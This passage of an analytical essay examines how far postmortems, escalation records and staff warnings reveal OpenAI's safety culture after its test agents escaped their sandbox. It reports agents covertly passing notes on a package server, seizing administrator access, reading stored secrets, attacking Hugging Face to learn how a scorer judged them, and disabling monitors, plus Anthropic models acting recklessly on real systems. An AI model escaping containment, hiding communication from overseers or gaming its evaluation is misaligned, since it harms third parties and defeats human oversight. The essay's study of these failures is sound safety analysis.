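Other researchers replied that some organisations, which they called high-reliability organisations, run hazardous systems for long periods with very few accidents. Karlene Roberts proposed that an organisation qualified if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but didn't. The researchers studied two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, and credited their reliability largely to how people worked. Leaders prioritised both safety and performance, staff agreed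 on those goals, people at every level could act on problems, and the organisations learned from near misses and had plenty of backup. On this view, culture greatly affects the accident rate, so an accident should count for more as evidence about culture.

Dulac and colleagues criticise both sides. They object that almost any organisation would count as highly reliable by Roberts's test, since one can imagine a possible failure in every second of operation. More importantly, the systems in these studies were not the kind Perrow had in mind. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. The people running these systems also had nearly full technical knowledge of them, and safety was often their main or only goal.

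None of that describes an AI lab very well. A closer comparison is the space shuttle, which Dulac and colleagues use as the opposite extreme. NASA had to fly it without fully understanding it. More than 3,000 of its roughly 4,000 most critical components had waivers, which allowed flights to go ahead even though engineers had not completely resolved a potential problem. The success of air traffic control therefore does little to help us estimate how many incidents a lab with an excellent culture would have.

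But in their view Perrow's conclusion doesn't follow either, because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts. These measures usually reduce performance or efficiency, so deciding whether to adopt them means deciding how much risk to accept. Culture therefore still matters, since an organisation's priorities help determine how complex and tightly coupled its systems are.

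Perrow's theory fits part of the Hugging Face incident. Agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages and took up one another's goals, which is the kind of unplanned interaction he described. The coupling was much looser than in a reactor, though. Engineers can safely pause a test of an AI model, and the agents were on Hugging Face's servers over three days. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach, which also suggests there was time to intervene. Perrow's theory is therefore a better defence of the models' escape than of the failure to notice it.

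### Many observations from one case

All these calculations count an incident as one event. *Experiencing the Improbable*, by Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira, distinguishes this view of rare events from one that treats an event as a chance to make sense of something unique. An investigator who spends three months on one incident will learn far more than the fact that it happened.

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) is the classic work on how organisations learn when history provides few examples. PSNet's *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (2008) summarises two strategies, experiencing an event more richly and simulating experience. The "or fewer" refers to the second, since people can also learn from things that nearly happened or that they only imagine. For example, a lab could work out what its agents would have done if the public dataset had held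 credentials for a hospital.

Beck and Plowman (2009), in *Experiencing Rare and Unusual Events Richly*, explain that an organisation can experience an event more richly by attending to more aspects of it as it unfolds, gathering interpretations from more people and more kinds of people, and considering different preferences about the outcome. At a lab, one manager might regard an aborted test as a week of wasted computing, while another regards it as proof that the safeguards work. When such differences become visible, March and his colleagues wrote, "organizations learn what they are". An argument over whether to call an event a failure may reveal more about a lab's culture than the event itself.

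March and colleagues did not promise that these methods would produce valid knowledge, and they recognised that an organisation's need to agree on an interpretation of events can compete with its need for an accurate one. Outsiders also face a statistical problem, because the many observations in a single case are not independent. Treating them as independent can make people very confident on the basis of little evidence.

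Suppose an investigator finds five failings in one incident, each twice as likely at a lab with a poor culture. The test had no monitoring, nobody was on call for it, no alert reached the security team, the run continued over a weekend, and the victim noticed first. If the failings were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32, and the estimated probability of a poor culture would rise from 30% to 93%. But if all five follow from one decision to leave internal tests unmonitored, the combined ratio is not much more than 2, and the estimate should rise only to about 46%. Similarly, Hugging Face's 17,000 recorded events describe in detail how the agents behaved on one weekend, but they are not 17,000 observations of how OpenAI's staff behave.

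A finding can also repeat some of the evidence already provided by the incident itself. If half of poor labs and a tenth of sound ones leave their risky tests unmonitored, the ratio is 5. But unmonitored tests are more likely to go wrong, so among labs that have just had an incident the figures might be 80% and 40%, a ratio of 2. Learning that the test was unmonitored then raises the estimate from 54% to 70%, rather than the 85% that a ratio of 5 would give.

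Interviews have the same weakness. Twenty employees who have all read the same internal account of an incident may each repeat a version of it. An investigator will learn more from observations that don't share a cause with the incident, such as how a different team, under a different manager, handled an alert three months earlier.

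## How far can a postmortem be trusted as evidence of culture?

Outsiders rarely get to interview a lab's staff, so much of what they know about an incident comes from a postmortem, an account of what happened, why, and what will change, usually written by the organisation that had the incident. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August 2026. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, published another the same day. Both accounts describe at length what the agents did, but they contain little about why people at OpenAI had set up and supervised the tests as they had.

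### A report on technical lessons

OpenAI had announced a narrow report from the start. Fortune (2026) reported that in July the company promised a review with external advisers and oversight from its Safety and Security Committee, followed by a technical report. OpenAI wrote in the report's introduction that it focused on technical lessons. A separate review of how the company responds when models misbehave in training and testing was still under way. That second review matters more for judging culture, because it concerns what people did with the warnings they had.

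The timeline at the end of OpenAI's report has about 70 entries, and only four of them clearly record something that OpenAI's staff did. It omits, for example, that on-call staff advised in June that there was no need to stop an evaluation. OpenAI mentions this advice in the body of the report but does not explain what instructions the staff had or who could have overruled them. OpenAI also wrote that the test environment's controls balanced security and utility according to its understanding of the threat at the time, but it did not say who decided on this balance or what they thought they were giving up.

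In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) pointed out other omissions. OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents. Its report contains no code and omits the agents' messages that its staff had shown at a security conference earlier in August, although OpenAI quoted several messages in a blog post the same day. Forlini found Hugging Face's postmortem, from 29 July, more technical. Hugging Face also had reasons to present itself well, but these differed from OpenAI's, so readers can be fairly confident of the dates that both companies give. However, Hugging Face could not observe OpenAI's management.

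Some claims in OpenAI's report are more credible than others. A company has little reason to invent facts that embarrass it, so OpenAI's admission that its monitoring had concentrated on internal coding rather than research is credible. The report's favourable claims, such as the estimate that OpenAI's current monitoring would have caught the attack early, need more checking. During the investigation, OpenAI tuned its monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If the current system shares that tuning, it might miss an unfamiliar attack even if it would catch this one again.

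OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. But CrowdStrike's formal role was to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers, and a client normally decides how much of such work becomes public. An internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board also oversaw the investigation and the fixes. The internal group's normal job includes judging whether safeguards are adequate, so its members may have had a part in the arrangements that failed.

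### What the promised fixes imply

OpenAI's plan of action is better evidence about the organisation than its narrative is, because each promised change implies that something was missing or inadequate.

| What OpenAI promised | What was probably missing in July | What the promise leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers that link types of model behaviour to a level of severity and a response | An agreed list of behaviours that staff had to escalate | Whether anyone had asked for such a list |
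| Clear rights to decide on pausing a test, isolating systems, notifying victims and restarting | Certainty about who could order a stop | Whether staff were reluctant to interrupt research |
| Monitoring of models' written reasoning throughout training and evaluation | Regular monitoring of research work | Whether the reason was cost, inattention or trust in the sandboxes |
| Tools to halt all evaluations of a given kind | A quick way to stop every run at once | Whether engineers had proposed one and lost out to other projects |

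The middle column should be read with some caution. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and was adding rules about misbehaving models to it, so it did have a plan, though one poorly suited to this kind of event. Some of the fixes were also unfinished. Under the heading "Changes made", OpenAI wrote that it was still developing the severity triggers, and it described most of the new protocol in the future tense.

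A promised fix is good evidence of a gap because a company is unlikely to announce a rule that its staff already had and followed. It is much weaker evidence of why the gap existed. OpenAI's decision rights may have been unclear because nobody had imagined that agents in a sandbox could cause an emergency, because the company had grown faster than its procedures, or because a manager had asked for clear rules and an executive had refused, since they would slow research down. Only the refusal would support the claim that shared priorities produced the deficiency, but in all three cases OpenAI would now promise to clarify decision rights. The promise therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for any two of these explanations.

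To choose between them, an investigator would need something like an old draft of the rules, a rejected request for staff or meeting minutes. The closest public evidence is the exchange between executives and employees that Frenkel and her colleagues reported, and it did not come from the postmortem.

One of the fixes could become evidence about priorities. OpenAI now expects on-call teams to pause an activity, and lose research time, if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. If OpenAI published how often teams paused a run and how often managers overruled them, outsiders could check whether the rule had changed anyone's habits.

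### Six days at OpenAI

The second report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), had outside authors, which removes one source of bias. It describes a visit at the end of July that OpenAI planned to last two days. After the investigators raised questions about their data and pointed out what was missing, the company invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

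The extra time improved the report. On the first two visits the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts of what agents had done and thought, and on the third they received a broader set of 1,196. Only on the third visit did they learn that a word in many of the messages, which they had taken for a phase of a project, was the name of an agent. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer would judge them. Early coverage said they did it to steal answers, but they already had a way to produce the answers.

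OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the seventh. None of them is about the company's management. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned fixes. It formally covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The earlier episodes in training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems were also out of scope. The investigators therefore could not judge how staff had handled the first signs of trouble in May.

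The investigators also had limited access. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had locked away even from its own researchers, and they had to request data instead of retrieving it themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data. With so much to read in so little time, they left much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

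The two reports cover the same events, but neither independently confirms the other. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work. OpenAI drew on their work and had supplied nearly all of their data, so a gap in the company's records could have led both teams to the same mistake.

### The right to redact

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except for a general description of the scope and terms of their work. To protect readers, the investigators state on the first page that, apart from the cuts they mention in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others.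 They also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that their work might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that these concerns had affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

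I see no reason to doubt that defence.

Pressure of this kind may soften an adjective or move a criticism to a footnote, but it is unlikely to change a date or a count of agents. It is most likely to affect remarks about the company. Wijk and colleagues described OpenAI's researchers as forthcoming and the exercise as an excellent precedent. They may well be right, but their praise is weak evidence that OpenAI has an open culture.

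The terms of such work vary a good deal. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of an earlier model under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to the company for approval. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a separate trial of deeper access, which included internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several flaws in the company's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. These evaluators saw more than the Hugging Face investigators did but could tell the public less. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what the company had cut.

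Critics object to the whole arrangement. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, in remarks that Common Dreams published, noted that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar complaint about four outside assessments that OpenAI announced in November. OpenAI will select the staff whom one of the assessors, Apollo Research, can interview, and may withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it has an interest of its own.)

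The best reply to the critics is that OpenAI had no legal duty to let anyone in, that it shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and that without the investigators the public would have had only the company's account in August. That justifies doing the work on OpenAI's terms, but not treating the topics those terms excluded as if someone had examined them and found nothing wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that investigators who examine management report a cultural problem at 60% of labs with a poor culture and, mistakenly, at 10% of labs with a sound one. If they report no problem, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44, and the 54% estimate from the earlier example falls to about 34%. If management is out of scope, they will report no problem at either kind of lab, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 54%. The lack of a finding about OpenAI's culture is therefore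 not evidence that the culture was sound.

### Investigating models and investigating managers

METR had asked for more than it got. In late July, it proposed that labs log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted to know, among other things, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also asked about the causes of the misbehaviour, including whether particular training runs had reinforced it and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with it.

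Investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

The August investigation was the narrower kind. It did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the agents would have gone further, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found traces of agents on other websites, including a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, which agents had edited nearly 30 times from May to July. A reader of the two August reports could easily have underestimated how far the activity had spread. This does not establish that OpenAI hid anything, since its report was about Hugging Face and it may not have known about the other sites.

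Even a full investigation of the kind METR proposes would leave most questions about culture open. METR looks for root causes mainly in a model's training, and it wants to uncover the model's motives. Its questions about active safeguards and planned fixes come closest to examining management. This emphasis is natural for an organisation that specialises in evaluating models, but the investigation would not settle whether OpenAI's priorities were at fault.

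OpenAI found that attempts to cheat had become more common during one of its training runs. Someone investigating the model would ask which tasks had rewarded the cheating, while someone investigating the culture would ask whether anyone was watching the rate at the time, whom they told, and who decided to continue training. Under METR's plan to interview staff, investigators could ask the questions about culture, provided they could choose whom to interview and the scope allowed those questions.

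### Anthropic's second explanation

The first explanation of an incident can also be wrong. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to have believed its targets were part of a simulation.

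In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had read the transcripts more closely, re-run the models from various points with altered evidence, and studied their internal activity. In the most worrying case, making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said, and that wanting to disclose quickly had limited its first analysis. Its first search had also missed some transcripts, through which staff discovered another incident while assembling material for METR.

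Explaining the incidents as an operational failure raises the question of who checked the test environment, while blaming a reckless model raises questions about training and about the tests before release, which had not led Anthropic to expect misbehaviour this severe. Both explanations matter, since Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But someone who judged its culture on the July account would have had no reason to ask about training. A quick first account is still useful, though its dates and list of affected systems deserve more trust than its explanation.

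Replacing a convenient explanation with a harsher one is some evidence of what Reason calls a learning culture. The evidence is weaker because METR was due to receive the transcripts, so Anthropic could expect outsiders to notice the same problems. The terms Anthropic gave METR are also encouraging. They allow eight weeks with the option to extend, cover transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permit employees to share confidential information. METR will have far more room to investigate than it had at OpenAI, but Anthropic's summary of the terms doesn't mention examining management.

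### A test for any postmortem

Six questions help to establish how much a postmortem can contribute to a judgement about culture:

1. Who wrote it, and what could they lose by being critical? This includes future access as well as money.
2. What was out of scope? It is best to find this out before reading the conclusions.
3. What could the authors see for themselves, and could they choose whom to interview?
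4. Who could cut or change the text, and can readers tell where they did?
5. Does it connect important decisions to people in identifiable roles, and explain what they knew and what alternatives they had?
6. Did anyone examine management, including deadlines, budgets and the treatment of earlier objections?

Authorship, scope, access and redaction affect how far to believe a postmortem and how much to read into its omissions. But even a fully independent report will reveal little about culture if the investigators did not examine decisions and management. If a lab's own postmortem, despite its bias, disclosed that a named executive had postponed the monitoring of internal tests to meet a launch date, that admission would be better evidence about the lab's priorities than 91 pages by outsiders on the behaviour of its agents.

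## What do ignored warnings and escalation records show?

In August, OpenAI wrote little about its management, but its report includes part of an escalation record, the alerts, messages and decisions that show who knew of a problem, whom they told and what they did. The table uses OpenAI's dates. The package server is Artifactory, a service that let agents download software and that they turned into a message board.

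| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI mentions no response |
| 27 June | An alert about a scan of the research network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 4–5 July | The package server crashed, and responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, saved its data and revoked the agents' credentials |
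| 6–7 July | A rebuilt server was running, with the known flaw blocked | Hacking tests resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by unidentified AI agents | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual access requests, then Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored | Responders stopped the tests and contacted Hugging Face |

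### From late May to 20 July

The message board started because agents were given impossible tasks. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a protein database it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the package server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the server to get onto the internet, partly with tips from the board. An internal team noticed some of this at around the same time.

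According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI knew in late May that its models were getting out, but it would be safer to say that one team knew. OpenAI has not said which team it was, whether that team could stop a run, or whether it told anyone. If the team kept quiet, OpenAI had a problem with reporting. If it told a manager who did nothing, the problem was closer to one of priorities. The team may also have mistaken what it saw for an ordinary bug, which would be an honest misjudgement.

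On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find out which are open. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network. On-call staff then advised that the run could continue.

A fairly innocent explanation for this is that someone who traces a port sweep to a hacking test may well think they have fully explained it. The responders also seem not to have known the most serious fact, that agents had given themselves administrator accounts on the server the evening before. OpenAI describes its staff finding this only on 5 July. Still, the agents' task in the test was to attack the targets assigned to them, and the responders knew that these agents were moving through OpenAI's own network.

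It is unclear who could have stopped the run. OpenAI wrote that the on-call staff "advised", so someone else may have had the final say, or nobody may have been sure who did. The company later promised to clarify who can pause a test, which makes unclear authority a plausible part of the explanation. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone weighed safety against a deadline that day.

OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have caught the July attack early. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the attack, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. Such an alert in July would have helped only if staff had drawn a different conclusion from it than they did from the alert on 27 June, when they correctly traced the source and let the run go on.

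The agents kept their administrator access for another week, until their own traffic crashed the server late on 4 July, a Saturday and a public holiday. Responders opened a security incident the next day and had a rebuilt server online about five and a half hours later.

OpenAI wrote that, at that time, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. Yet responders had identified the board on 27 June. Either the leaders never received this information, or they received it without an explanation of why it mattered. This is the firmest finding in the record because it doesn't depend on opinions about what staff should have foreseen.

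Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (2026) gives a slightly different account, based on a conference talk by OpenAI executives. It reports that the company discovered the messages in early July and removed the agents' ability to post them. Both accounts can be true if engineers closed the route without telling their leaders what the agents had used it for.

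Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC, and by that afternoon they had built a new message board out of folder names. Wijk and colleagues report that experiments beginning on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents, so OpenAI did not limit itself to a small trial of the repairs.

The restart is the best evidence about priorities among the choices in the record. On 27 June, the run would continue unless somebody stopped it. By 7 July, the tests had stopped, and somebody had to decide to start them again when staff already knew that an intruder had taken over the server and left a permanent account on it.

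But the decision to restart could also have come from misjudging what kind of problem this was. Staff had found a software flaw, blocked it and reported it to the manufacturer, which in ordinary security work would be a good reason to resume. But they had not changed the agents' tendency to look for another flaw. OpenAI later wrote that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. To tell whether the cause was haste or misdiagnosis, an investigator would need to know who approved the restart and whether anybody asked for more time, and OpenAI's account includes neither detail.

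On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Nobody seems to have asked whether the attacking agents might be OpenAI's, although the company had found its package server compromised twelve days earlier. Outside criminals using AI may have seemed more likely.

Agents set off the 19 July alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems, so it did not concern Hugging Face either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. When they warned Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's package server during its own investigation. OpenAI therefore discovered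 its role partly because its agents had gone on to attack OpenAI itself.

OpenAI then moved quickly, blocking ExploitGym the same day and stopping all training and use of the main model on 25 July. Someone at the company evidently could stop work once they recognised an emergency. This makes it more likely that the failures of 27 June and 7 July happened because people didn't recognise one, although an on-call engineer has less power to stop work than executives do after their models have hacked another company.

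### Judging a decision after the disaster

Axios reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The Next Web went further, writing in its headline that the signals "could have prevented" the breach. OpenAI had conceded only that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An earlier response might not have prevented the breach, but people easily overlook this once they know the outcome.

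Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect, hindsight bias, in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, students read an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and a list of four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the war had ended. Four other groups each read that a different outcome had occurred. Everyone estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

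Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. The estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among students who believed it had happened. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but their estimates were still too high.

Everyone who now reads about the port sweep of 27 June knows about Hugging Face, and Fischhoff's results suggest that trying to ignore that knowledge will not help much. A fairer way to apply aviation's substitution test would be to give experienced responders fifty alerts from that spring and early summer, including this one, and ask which runs they would have stopped.

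Hindsight can also be checked against what specialists expected. One of the outside investigators published an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and that surprise is some evidence in OpenAI's favour. But outsiders had not seen what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June. Another escape by agents was also much easier to foresee than 700 of them joining an attack on another company.

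Outcome bias is a separate error, in which people judge a decision by its result even when they know what the odds were. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), which reports five studies. In the first, 20 undergraduates read about medical decisions, including a doctor's decision to perform a heart operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it.

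The students rated the decision on a scale from −3 to +3, both in a version where the operation succeeded and in one where the patient died. The doctor knew the same things in both versions, but the average rating fell from a little under 1 when the patient lived to about 0 when he died. When Baron and Hershey asked, students said that outcomes ought not to affect such judgements.

The staff on call on 27 June were in a similar position to the doctor. Responders at other labs have probably let odd-looking test runs continue too, and if nothing came of it, nobody will ever write about them. Whether the advice was reasonable depends on how often such runs cause harm and what would have been lost by pausing. The advice may still have been wrong. Pausing for a few hours to examine the server would have used up some research time, but it could have been worthwhile even if only one such run in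 a hundred ended badly.

### A warning that executives answered

An old email preserves what its author wrote at the time, though hindsight can change how people read it. Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives about the monitoring of tests. The reply, which Frenkel and her colleagues reported in the *New York Times* on 29 September, was about release dates. The employees said no additional security protocols followed.

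In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) quotes the article's opening and concludes that OpenAI should replace its management. The evidence is good but uneven. Reporters saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards is based only on the employees' accounts.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was committed to security, took every concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting problems. But the two employees had reported the problem and were complaining about what executives did afterward.

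This exchange is stronger evidence about priorities than a missed alert, which can have innocent causes such as bad software. The executives said what they were putting first. They had also received the concern, since they replied to it, and they had the power to act on it, so neither a lost message nor unclear authority explains the result.

This evidence isn't conclusive, however. The executives may have believed that the sandboxes were secure enough without more monitoring, and a newspaper's summary may leave out part of what they said. Delay could also have harmed safety, since OpenAI used these tests to learn what its models could do. A reply explaining why the existing monitoring was adequate would have been much less damaging, even if it had turned out to be wrong.

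Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many warnings staff raised or how many of them executives heeded, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. Some invented figures show how much it matters. Suppose executives cite a deadline to dismiss 5% of security warnings at a lab with a sound culture and 30% at a lab with a poor one. If an investigator picks one warning at random and finds that it was dismissed this way, the likelihood ratio is 6, which raises the 54% estimate from the earlier example to about 88%. A missed alert might have a ratio of only 1.5, which would raise the same 54% to 64%.

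Reporters look for warnings that executives dismissed, so the warnings they report are not a random sample. If staff at each lab raise 40 warnings a year and executives decide each case independently, the chance of at least one dismissal is 87% at the sound lab and almost 100% at the poor one. Learning that a lab had at least one dismissal therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.15, which raises the estimated probability that its safety culture is poor from 54% to 57%.

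The reporting offers some hints about how common such dismissals were. Two employees told Frenkel and her colleagues that staff had repeatedly raised concerns about the security of tests over several months, and that some of their questions were dismissed or answered very slowly. Employees also said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. This would help an investigator decide whose records to request, but it does not establish that either man answered the two emails.

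In November, a Reuters investigation reported the same pattern in earlier years. The story, carried by NDTV as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, cites five people who said staff had raised security concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Many of the warnings were about spies and stolen technology, so they have little direct bearing on escaping models. But three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as its sandboxes, which staff often modified without always testing the changes. OpenAI replied that it now conducts regular reviews.

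These accounts make an isolated lapse a less likely explanation. But they don't show how often executives put speed first, because the two news organisations may have shared some anonymous sources, and employees whose warnings led to prompt fixes have little reason to contact a reporter.

Frenkel and her colleagues also describe two warnings from outside the company whose outcomes are clearer. OpenAI eventually listened to both, but only after the researchers persisted. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. They say that the company at first dismissed their findings, but Stuckey later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, a report from the Objective-See Foundation made little progress through the official channel until one of the foundation's researchers contacted people he knew at OpenAI. The company then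 fixed the flaw and paid $500.

### What the archives changed about *Challenger*

The best-known study of an escalation record is about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold had stiffened the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint.

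The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged this advice during a conference call, and one of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. As at OpenAI, people with authority apparently responded to a warning by talking about the schedule.

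Diane Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct, and the presidential commission's published report seemed to support her. NASA managers had repeatedly waived a launch constraint on the joint, and they had not told the most senior officials about the engineers' objections. Vaughan then turned to the files behind the report. The commission had gathered more than 122,000 pages of documents, which went to the National Archives along with interview transcripts.

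In these files, the waivers that had looked like violations were part of a formal NASA procedure that required a technical justification and a review. The managers had also followed the reporting rules when they decided whom to tell about the call. Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly kept to the rules, but that the understanding of acceptable risk behind those rules had drifted.

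The drift began after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, when engineers found that hot gas had damaged an O-ring. The design did not allow for this damage. They ran tests, calculated how much damage a ring could suffer and still seal the joint, and classed the risk as acceptable. When later flights came back with worse damage, they found technical grounds for accepting that too. This normalisation of deviance went through official reviews, so someone who read enough of the paperwork could have found evidence of it.

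Even Mulloy's remark about April looks less damning in context. Vaughan found that NASA's reviewers routinely attacked engineers' arguments, and that Mulloy was objecting to a new temperature limit that Thiokol proposed on the eve of a launch, with data that did not clearly support it. Some signs of pressure remain. During the private discussion, a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. But Vaughan's findings are a reason to be careful with a single quoted reply, including the one from OpenAI's executives.

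The archives showed far more about NASA's culture than the accident alone could have, and they corrected the impression given by a smaller set of documents. OpenAI's published record is much smaller. It has one sentence about the advice of 27 June and nothing about how on-call staff had handled earlier alerts.

A similar drift may have happened at OpenAI. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an anonymous employee as saying that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that staff always tried to patch the holes. Models had also reportedly shut down monitoring systems in earlier tests. If each escape ended with a patch and no visible harm, staff may have come to see escapes as routine maintenance and the restart on 7 July as the end of another repair.

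Old versions of the on-call instructions would help to test this. If they once required staff to stop any run whose agents left their sandbox, but later allowed such runs to continue, the engineers on 27 June may have been following a rule that had weakened. If the instructions still required a stop, an investigator would want to know why the staff ignored them, and whether they usually did.

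## What do staffing changes and later conduct add?

Outsiders can see who has left OpenAI since July and how the company has handled later incidents, though they can't read its old on-call instructions. This evidence covers months instead of days, but it is easy to misread. Several news outlets may have done so in August when they reported the end of one of OpenAI's safety teams.

### The Preparedness team

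OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023 to assess whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, less than two weeks after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied disbanding the team on 18 August. Engadget had repeated the story but apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and wrote that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

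Both accounts say that different senior staff are now responsible for biological risks, cyberattacks and other dangers. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody seems to have lost a job, and Scandinaro moved to work on AI that improves itself.

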